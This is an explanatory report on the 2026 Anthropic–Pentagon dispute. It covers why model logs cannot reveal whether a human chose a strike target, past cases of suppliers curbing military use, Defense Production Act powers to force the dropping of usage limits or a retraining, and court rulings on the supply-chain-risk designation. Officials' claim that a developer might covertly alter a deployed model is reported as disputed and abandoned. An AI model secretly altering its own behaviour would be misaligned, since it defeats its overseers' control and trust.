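Some violations leave no trace in a model's log, so no classifier reading the log can detect them. A log typically records the prompt, the answer, the time and the user's account, but it doesn't record what people did with the answer.

A model's log can look the same whether or not a human chose the target. For example, a log might show a user asking at 2:14 a.m. which of six vehicles is most likely to be carrying a missile launcher, and the model ranking them. At 2:31 a.m. an aircraft destroys the top-ranked vehicle. An officer may have studied the video for 15 minutes, rejected the model's reasoning and chosen the same vehicle on other grounds. Or the software may have passed the ranking straight to the aircraft with no human involved. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would cover only the second case.

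The log also can't show whether the military had a lawful basis for collecting the data in a prompt, or whether analysts ran the forbidden part of a task on another company's model. It may be incomplete, too. In the Bitmanagement case, the US Navy failed to track its use of the company's software as the licence required, and an agency that runs its own logging could leave similar gaps.

An auditor would need records from the wider military system to find out whether a human approved a strike. Wei and Shu propose a log that covers the model and version used, the prompts, any rules the system triggered, human interventions and the outcomes of actions. They want the state to own this log, so the developer would need permission to read it.

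Even a recorded approval is weak evidence of how carefully the officer considered it. If the log shows that one officer approved 40 targets in four minutes, an auditor has good reason to ask what the officer checked. But a developer that can see only its own model's prompts and answers would not learn how quickly the officer approved the targets.

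## Has a technology company ever stopped or investigated a military customer's use?

Several technology companies have stopped or investigated a military customer's use of their products, but none is known to have stopped a use on a classified American network. In 2025 Microsoft investigated an Israeli military unit and cut off some of its cloud services. In 2022 SpaceX refused to provide satellite coverage for a Ukrainian attack, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after its staff protested. In Anthropic's case, an executive apparently only asked a contractor about a military operation, and the Pentagon took the question as a warning.

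### Anthropic's question about an operation

Anthropic's question to Palantir became public in mid-February 2026, after press reports that the military had used Claude in the Maduro raid. A senior administration official described the question in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026).

Accounts differ on what Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's use. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official says an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive *whether* Claude had been used. The Wall Street Journal's sources said an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart *how* the model had been deployed, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. The second question suggests that Anthropic already knew Claude had been used in some way. In both accounts,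 Anthropic had to ask its contractor for information about Claude.

Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that the exchange took place at a regular check-in between Anthropic and Palantir. This fits Anthropic's description of the inquiry as routine, though the Palantir executive interpreted it as disapproval.

The Pentagon objected to what the question implied. An official told Fox News that it indicated Anthropic "might not approve" if the raid had used Claude. Fortune reported that Michael, worried about a refusal in the next such operation, took the matter to Hegseth.

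Hegseth raised the Palantir exchange with Amodei when they met on 24 February. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Amodei denied that Anthropic had expressed concerns or had discussed the raid with Palantir "beyond standard operating conversations". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before the government acted against Anthropic on 27 February, that the company had no objection to the use.

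The court record adds little about the question. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked it of a software vendor that supports military operations. He did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Rita Lin asked what the executive had said. James Harlow, the government's lawyer, replied that this was not suitable for the public record, according to Parloff (2026), but he described it as a question about whether it was right to use Anthropic's technology in an ongoing operation. Lin asked whether the record ruled out a more practical question, such as whether using Claude there was a good idea, and Harlow said it did. But in her ruling four weeks later, Lin found that the record did not settle what the question had been about.

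Harlow also argued that no company executive has any business questioning how or why the military uses the company's technology. That would make even a request for information improper, not just a veto. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that one executive had asked a third party a question and that nobody had tried to interfere.

The D.C. Circuit described something more serious, writing that "a dispute arose" over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, which called the use "clearly permitted" under the terms. Neither ban obviously applied to a raid by American troops on a foreign president. The two courts worked from separate records, so the appeals judges may have seen evidence of a dispute that Lin did not.

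The operation in the court record may not have been the Maduro raid. Harlow called the operation ongoing, but according to press accounts, the question came after the raid, which was over within hours. He may have meant the wider American campaign around Venezuela. He can't have meant the war with Iran, which began after Amodei gave his assurance. But according to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court noted press reports, submitted by Anthropic itself, that linked the episode to the raid. Hegseth's remarks on 24 February also point to the raid.

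### The meeting of 4 December 2025

The Pentagon's other main example is a meeting a month before the raid. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said there that the department would have to call "to seek authorization" for an exception to a red line. Michael did not give this account until 24 March 2026, after Anthropic had sued, when he was explaining his memorandum's accusation that the company wanted an approval role.

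An official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a looser version, in which Amodei answered the question about a missile attack by saying, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and "we'd work it out". Anthropic also denies this version.

The wording matters because a duty to seek authorization gives the company the decision, while an offer to work something out could mean either that or a supplier's promise to help in an emergency. Lin read even Michael's version as an offer to permit an exception to an otherwise absolute ban.

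The written evidence favours Anthropic, but it dates from after the meeting. In an email of 15 January, Amodei said the proposed limits came from what Anthropic knew about its models' failures, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Neither side has publicly described a case in which the military called Anthropic to ask for an exception, so nobody knows how the company would have answered.

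Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested that the department may simply never want to have to ask Amodei for permission. In *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk* (Wittes and Rozenshtein, 2026), he called it "quite defensible" that the military should make such decisions, but strongly criticised how it had treated Anthropic.

### Claude in the Iran campaign

President Trump announced the ban on Anthropic's technology on the afternoon of Friday 27 February. By Saturday morning the United States was at war with Iran, and the military was still using Claude.

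Claude was still in active use in the Iran operations on 5 March, a day after the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of its designation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). A defence official had said the designation took effect immediately. The use did not violate the president's order, which allowed for the six-month phase-out.

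There is no public sign that Anthropic objected. Amodei said the company would keep supplying the military as long as the government allowed. Withdrawing would have been difficult anyway. Anthropic could not shut off the models it had already delivered, and Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth had also announced that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months.

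The Pentagon was trying to stop using Anthropic's products during a war while Anthropic offered to keep supplying them, the reverse of what the Pentagon had said it feared. At the July hearing, government lawyers said the department expected to finish removing the products by 30 September. The episode provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's limits held. If Claude had helped to direct a weapon with no human involved, Anthropic would have had no direct way of finding out.

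### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's case comes closest to a successful audit by a supplier. In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, the company said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

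On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Leaked documents showed that by July Microsoft servers held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland. Sources in the unit said the system had helped prepare air strikes.

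Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The Guardian reported that some executives doubted whether employees in Israel had shared everything they knew during the first review.

On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled some services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. He wrote that Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's content, and that reviewers had used the company's own records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft was enforcing an existing restriction, since its standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

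Microsoft's billing records could show that a customer was storing an enormous amount of data, but not whether the data were phone calls or satellite images. Journalists reported what the data were. Smith credited their reporting, and noted that it drew on sources outside Microsoft whose information the company couldn't obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft also had much more to search than a model developer would have on a classified network, since its own engineers had worked with the customer and written emails about the work.

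The surveillance probably continued after Microsoft ended its part in it. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said losing Microsoft's services had not damaged the military's capabilities.

### Starlink in Ukraine

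Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became essential to Ukraine's army soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. SpaceX runs the network and chooses where it works, so it can deny service in a particular area without touching the customer's equipment.

The first widely read account of how SpaceX used that power was wrong. In September 2023 The Washington Post published an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk. Isaacson wrote that a year earlier Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea, and that Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet then lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol, the fleet's base. Isaacson accepted the correction, and the Post amended the excerpt.

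In the corrected account, Musk declined to provide a new service rather than cutting off an existing one during an attack. He still made a decision about a single operation, and he knew its target because Ukraine needed his help to carry it out. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without the government's permission, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn it on.

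A more serious allegation came in July 2025, when Reuters reported that Musk had told SpaceX in late September 2022 to shut off coverage in areas that Ukraine was trying to retake, including parts of the Kherson region. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order. According to its report, at least a hundred terminals lost service, Ukrainian soldiers lost contact with each other, drones stopped sending pictures, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. Musk appears to have feared that a Russian defeat could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A SpaceX spokesperson suggested that the report was inaccurate, without saying which parts. The correction to Isaacson's book concerned a different place and decision, so it doesn't settle this dispute.

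In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, publicly acknowledged that the company had taken steps to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. She said Ukraine had used Starlink in ways that were "not part of any agreement", but she did not object to soldiers using it to communicate.

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine under a contract. Until then, governments, donors and SpaceX itself had paid for the service, and Ukraine had few commitments it could hold the company to. Of these cases, the reported shutdown around Kherson most closely resembles what American officials say they fear from a vendor.

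### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to the huge amount of video its drones collect. Google joined that September as a subcontractor and helped build software that picked out objects such as vehicles. Most of its employees knew nothing about the work. Some found out and discussed it on an internal mailing list, and Gizmodo reported Google's involvement in March 2018.

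Google said the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". It also said the pilot project used open-source tools and unclassified data. Many employees were not reassured, because better analysis of drone video could help the military choose whom to strike. About 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to leave the project, and around a dozen resigned.

On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not seek to renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later the company published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Its leaders had agreed to the work and knew roughly what it was for. They changed their minds because staff objected, not because they had discovered a hidden use.

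Google worked on Maven until its contract ended, and other contractors continued the project. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which later included Claude, grew out of the same programme. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and a little over a year later it reportedly agreed to supply models to the Pentagon for any lawful purpose.

### How the companies found out, and what they could withdraw

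| Case | How the company learned of the use | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 operation | Apparently by asking Palantir | Asked a question; later said it had no objection | The Pentagon reconsidered the partnership |
| Anthropic, Iran campaign | Not public | Offered to keep supplying the military | Use continued during the phase-out |
| Microsoft, 2025 | From journalists, then its own business records | Disabled some storage and AI services | The unit had reportedly already moved its data |
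| SpaceX, Crimea, 2022 | From the customer's request | Refused to extend coverage | The sea drones failed to reach the fleet |
| SpaceX, Kherson region, 2022 (disputed) | Not public | Reportedly shut off coverage | A Ukrainian encirclement reportedly failed |
| Google, 2018 | Its leaders agreed to the work; most staff heard from colleagues or the press | Declined to renew the contract | Other contractors took over |

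No company in these cases publicly said that its own monitoring had uncovered the use. Microsoft may have had the technical means to look at what Unit 8200 was storing, but it had promised its customers that it wouldn't. It relied on people inside the unit talking to reporters. Leaks also happen in the United States, as those about the Maduro raid show, but an American official who gives a reporter classified details risks prison. A developer can't count on such leaks, and they may omit the facts needed to determine whether anyone broke its terms. The reports on the raid, for example, didn't establish what Claude had done.

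Microsoft, SpaceX and Google could all act without reading a customer's classified data. Microsoft and SpaceX controlled a running service, and Google could stop sending engineers. They also didn't need the kind of proof a court would require. Microsoft only had to satisfy itself that its terms had been broken, and business records and a credible newspaper report were enough. A developer that has handed its model to a government cloud has no running service to switch off. Its position is closer to Google's, because it can finish what it agreed to do and decline to do more.

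A supplier that acts on partial evidence may be wrong, and the customer bears most of that risk. If The Guardian had misidentified the data, Microsoft would have cut off a lawful customer, but that customer could have appealed and bought storage elsewhere, while a soldier who loses a radio link during an advance can do neither. Judging from these cases, a supplier's withdrawal also matters most when the customer has no substitute. Unit 8200 had another cloud provider and the Pentagon had other contractors for Maven, so both could carry on, but Ukraine had nothing comparable to Starlink. In early 2026, when Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, the Pentagon had some reason to think it was in Ukraine's position, although Anthropic, unlike SpaceX, could not switch off the military's access.

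These are only the cases that became public, most of them because someone was angry enough to talk. A company that turned down a military request, or persuaded an official to drop one, would have good reason to keep that private.

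## Can the government force a company to drop its limits?

Normally the government can't force a company to drop its limits. A company may refuse to sell to the military on terms it dislikes, and the military may refuse to buy. The main exception is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president order companies to supply what national defence requires. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, but the government never carried out the threat. No court has decided whether the Act can override an AI developer's limits.

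The Supreme Court said in Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co. (1940) that the government may choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private business does. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom "to select the AI vendor of its choice". A company is just as free to choose its customers and terms until it signs a contract, and then it has to do what it promised.

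Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the Pentagon could have declined to renew Anthropic's contract and moved to a competitor. But Claude was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems. Forcing Anthropic to drop its restrictions offered a way to keep using Claude without them.

### What the Act lets the president order

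The powers to compel are in Title I of the Act. The Pentagon regularly uses one of them, priority. An official attaches a rating to a purchase order, and the supplier has to fill that order before any unrated ones. The two ratings are DO and DX, and DX orders go first. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that a rated order would give the military the same AI service that everyone else gets, but ahead of other customers. That wouldn't affect the company's usage policy.

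Title I also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by any company he finds capable of the work, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But these broader powers are largely untested in court. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, called the allocation power's broad wording the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching", and found that presidents had barely used the power since the Korean War.

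Hegseth probably could not have allocated Claude by himself. Executive Order 13603 lets the Pentagon rate its own purchases, but an order allocating AI services would normally come from the Department of Commerce. Commerce's rules reserve allocation for supply problems that rated orders can't solve. The government would struggle to show a shortage of Claude because copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, although the computing power needed to run it can be scarce.

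The president must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence before controlling how it is distributed in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires it only for control of the civilian market. An order for one company's model on military networks probably wouldn't need the finding.

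### Refusing an order, and the penalties

A supplier can't reject a rated order just because it dislikes what the buyer plans to do. Under Commerce's rules, it normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. It may reject the order if it doesn't supply the item or perform the service, or if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". It has to apply these grounds equally to all its customers, and Commerce can direct it to accept the order anyway.

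Wilfully disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term might worry an executive. The government can also ask a court to make the company comply. If the company obeys the order, other customers can't win damages for delays that result.

Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought Anthropic would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. A judge can sometimes grant one within days.

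### Supplying the same model without the contract limits

The government could order a company to supply its existing model without the contractual bans, which is roughly what Hegseth threatened.

The government would argue that it was asking for the same product, because the model's weights are identical whether or not the contract bans mass surveillance. Only the terms of sale would change. If the government used allocation, it could also rely on the president's power to set conditions.

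Anthropic would reply that its usage policy is part of the service it sells. It doesn't offer Claude to anyone without the two bans, so the order would be for a service it doesn't perform. It could also argue that the bans are among its regularly established terms, which the Pentagon was refusing to meet.

Both of Anthropic's arguments have weaknesses. The phrase "terms of sale or payment" may cover only matters such as price and delivery. Anthropic had also dropped most of its other restrictions for the department, so the government could say that Anthropic's terms were always negotiable. Anthropic's best answer is that every version of its military policy contained these two bans.

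Bullock considered neither side's case "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. That seems right on the statute's wording alone, but the government would have to use allocation to rely on that wording, and its own rules reserve allocation for supply problems.

An order of this kind would have changed little for the copies of Claude that the military already had, because Anthropic had no practical way to enforce the bans on them. The department needed the company's cooperation mainly for later models, and an order for a model that Anthropic hasn't yet built is harder to describe as an order for an existing product.

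### Retraining the model to stop refusing

The government could go further and order a developer to retrain its model so that it stops refusing certain requests. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, interpreted Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make a company "redesign the safety architecture of its product". Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon more likely wanted only the contractual bans removed.

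An order to retrain would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Baker reports that some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe they can force companies to accept orders for products they don't ordinarily make. He disagrees, writing that if Congress had wanted that, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

Some of the Act's text supports the government. The Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, and government lawyers could argue that retraining Claude qualifies.

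Courts might still want clearer statutory language, because under the major questions doctrine judges are sceptical when the executive claims a vast power from an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency or national security laws. Only two other justices joined him on that point, so lower courts don't have to follow it. The government could also distinguish the tariff case, because Congress plainly wrote Title I to let presidents compel companies, though it is unclear how much they can compel.

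The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing new software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple's help, finding that the government wanted the court to give it "authority that Congress chose not to confer". A magistrate in California had ordered Apple to help with a different phone, but the FBI found another way into it and dropped the case before any appeal court ruled. The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows it to compel companies.

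Forced retraining also raises a First Amendment question, since the government generally can't make people express views they reject. Anthropic could argue that choosing what a model will and won't say is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of articles. Claude's written constitution gives Anthropic better evidence for this than most software companies have. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies' decisions about what their algorithms show are sometimes protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle goes.

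The government could cite Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006) in response. In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress require universities to admit military recruiters or lose federal money. The Court reasoned that the law regulated what universities did, and that nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the universities' own. Similarly, an intelligence analyst who knew that the Pentagon had ordered the retraining would hardly mistake the model's answers for Anthropic's opinions. This argument is weaker if Anthropic's own engineers have to write the examples that teach the model to help with surveillance. Legal scholars disagree on whether training a model is speech.

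The Pentagon might avoid much of the speech problem by doing the retraining itself. It would need the weights, the right to modify them and enough skill to do so without damaging the model. Anthropic's claim would then be mainly about its property, and courts usually resolve such claims against the government by ordering it to pay.

### What the president could do without the Act

If the Act doesn't authorise an order, the president's position as commander in chief probably doesn't either. The leading case is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the army needed the steel. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure.

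In Truman's time, the Defense Production Act let the president requisition property. Truman's lawyers admitted that he hadn't used this power, and called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let the power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who simply seized a model's weights today would therefore have less support in the Act than was available to Truman.

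Courts usually test a president's power using Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in Youngstown. That power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Jackson also wrote that being commander in chief of the armed forces doesn't make a president commander in chief of the country's industries. In the AI case, the two sides would disagree about how to read Congress's decision to keep Title I but drop requisition. Anthropic would argue that Congress rejected seizure, while the government would argue that Title I still authorises most of what it wants.

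Jackson gave presidents much more freedom to direct the armed forces. A president could probably order troops who already had a copy of Claude to use it in a way the contract forbade, and leave the question of compensation for later. Forcing a private company's engineers to change the model is closer to what Truman tried to do.

An older law, section 18 of the Selective Service Act, lets the president order "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses. There is no public sign that officials threatened Anthropic with it. A court would have to decide whether a language model counts as an article or material. Taking over the company's offices also wouldn't make its staff stay and retrain the model.

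The June 2026 White House memorandum against vendors blocking AI systems doesn't add to these powers. It can set what officials must demand in a contract, but it doesn't bind a company that hasn't signed one.

### Essential to defence, or a threat to it

Hegseth's two threats of 24 February were hard to reconcile. Excluding Anthropic as a supply chain risk implied that the military could do without Claude, while using the Defense Production Act (DPA) implied that Claude was too important to lose. By 27 February, the administration had apparently given up on using the DPA, and Trump said of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". Endrias and Rozenshtein call this "DPA whiplash".

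Judge Lin treated the threat to use the Act as evidence against the government. She wrote that using it would have meant Anthropic was "essential to national security rather than a threat to it", which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

The two positions are partly compatible. A military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and has more reason to worry about that supplier when it has no substitute. Officials who believed this might sensibly force the company to keep supplying its model for a few months while they looked for a replacement. But they would have no good reason to order a company they suspected of sabotage to retrain the model, since that would give it a chance to tamper with the model.

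The threat may have been meant mainly as pressure. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. But Amodei refused two days later.

### Whether the power has been used, and what Congress may change

Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported on 2 March that the Pentagon had not invoked the Act against Anthropic. There is no public sign that the government has since used it to force any AI developer to supply a model or drop a restriction. The Trump administration has used it for other purposes in 2026, including energy projects and, in June, munitions and supply chains.

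President Biden applied the Act to AI developers, but only to get information. His 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used Title VII to make companies report how they trained and tested powerful models. Some Republicans called even that overreach. The order makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but filing reports is a much smaller obligation than supplying a model for surveillance.

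On 4 March the House Financial Services Committee rejected an amendment responding to the dispute by 25 votes to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, had proposed barring agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to let their technology be used in certain harmful ways. The amendment addressed retaliation against a company that refuses, which is a different problem from an order to supply.

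In April the same committee voted 41 to 0 for the DPA Modernization Act, which would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 and narrow Title I. The bill would let the president use Title I only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. That limit would do little to protect an AI developer, because a president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress. The Congressional Research Service found no matching Senate bill as of mid-August.

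Congress has instead kept the existing law going with short extensions. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law signed in early September moved the date to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). Title I is therefore still in force in early December, but it will expire within days unless Congress renews it again. The Act previously lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, but those already awarded stay in effect, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone.

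## Can the government exclude a company for insisting on limits?

The government may stop buying from a company whose limits it dislikes, and neither court in the Anthropic dispute doubted that. The courts disagreed about whether officials may also exclude the company as a supply chain risk, which keeps military contractors from using its products in their work for the Department of War. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the department broke the law by excluding Anthropic under a 2010 statute. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel exclusion under a 2018 statute, and that exclusion is still in force.

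### The two statutes

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried that the globalisation of the computer industry had left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for using it, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted, described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit set out its terms, which are similar to those of § 3252 but looser.

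| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Secretary of War | The head of a federal agency |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" how the system works | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works |
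| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | The statute doesn't require it in advance | Before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| What the exclusion covers | National security systems, and technology bought for them | The agency's contracts and subcontracts for information technology |
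| Where to challenge it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because Hegseth used both statutes on the same day and Congress had assigned challenges under the newer one to a single court.

The differences between "adversary" and "any person", and between "subvert" and "manipulate", mattered most. Subverting a system means undermining it, usually in secret, while manipulating it can mean that or just handling it with skill.

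### The Michael memorandum

Hegseth announced the designation on Friday 27 February. Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page risk assessment, which is dated the following Monday. Hegseth signed the formal determination on the Tuesday.

Michael's central argument was that by writing contract limits that went beyond the law, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk". A contract term is not sabotage, so he linked the two through distrust of the company, writing that it might disable the model or change its behaviour if it thought the military had crossed its red lines.

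Michael described the risk as growing in stages. It began as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". It rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when, by his account, it asked for an approval role in operations. Then Anthropic used the talks for public relations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active operations. Michael wrote that by then the company was an "unacceptable national security threat".

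None of these stages involves Anthropic doing anything to its software. Michael claimed that the company could interfere with a model already in use, but this was wrong, and the government later stopped defending the claim. Without it, his argument is that nobody can fully inspect a language model, so the military has to trust whoever trains it. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every developer. Michael distinguished Anthropic from the others by his judgement of its character, and much of his evidence was the company's public statements. Relying on those statements left the designation open to challenge under the First Amendment.

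### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August. She reviewed three of them: President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and the formal designation under § 3252. She decided the case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the main facts.

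For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government argued that contract talks are not speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been arguing in public about how far the government should use AI for surveillance and weapons. The government did not dispute that its response would discourage speech. In a brief, 38 employees of major AI companies had told Lin that the measures discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks.

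She relied largely on officials' words to determine the government's reasons. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" while announcing the punishment. Michael had complained that the company "opted to publicly spat" with the department.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this, for two main reasons. First, Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work. Second, the government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract required. If so, she reasoned, Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the government's terms. This second inference isn't conclusive, since officials might have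 trusted the company more once it had agreed.

The government has more control over the speech of its employees and contractors than over that of the public. Courts weigh the two sides' interests under a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a schoolteacher. Lin found that the test did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even if it did apply, because the ban covered agencies with no security role and was much broader than any risk of a tampered model could justify. At the July hearing, she had asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

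Her due process ruling concerned how the government had acted. Although a company has no right to a government contract, it has a right to be considered for one on the same terms as others. If officials take away that right and also damage the company's reputation, the Fifth Amendment normally entitles it to notice and a chance to respond first. Lin relied on *Hesai Technology*, a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

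In an emergency, officials can act first and hear objections later, for example to stop a suspected terrorist group from moving its money. Lin found no emergency here. A delivered copy of Claude could not change, and the department decided when to install a new one. Advance notice would also have let Anthropic correct Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models. Instead, Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation through the lawsuit.

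Lin then held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which she read as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. She wrote that a technology vendor that "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms" does not thereby become a potential adversary. Even giving the department as much deference as the law permits, she found no reason to suspect secret sabotage.

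The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to decide whether less intrusive measures would work and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without discussing any such measures. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one by Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael said a reorganisation had given his office the job, but Lin pointed out that he did not say anyone had changed the regulation. The department called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed because better information might have changed the decision.

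Finally, she found the designation arbitrary because the stated reasons did not match the evidence. The department prepared its justification after Hegseth had announced the result, then changed it during the lawsuit. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as hostile, Michael wrote in an email that a deal was "very close". The government might argue that a deal would have removed the risk, but that holds only if the risk came from the contract terms, and Michael had also said that the company itself could not be trusted.

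Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, ruling that the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked the power to tell agencies to stop using its products. But she found that nine agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully in carrying out his order, because the order punished Anthropic for its speech and gave the company no hearing.

By then, the government had conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to make military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. It had also accepted that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

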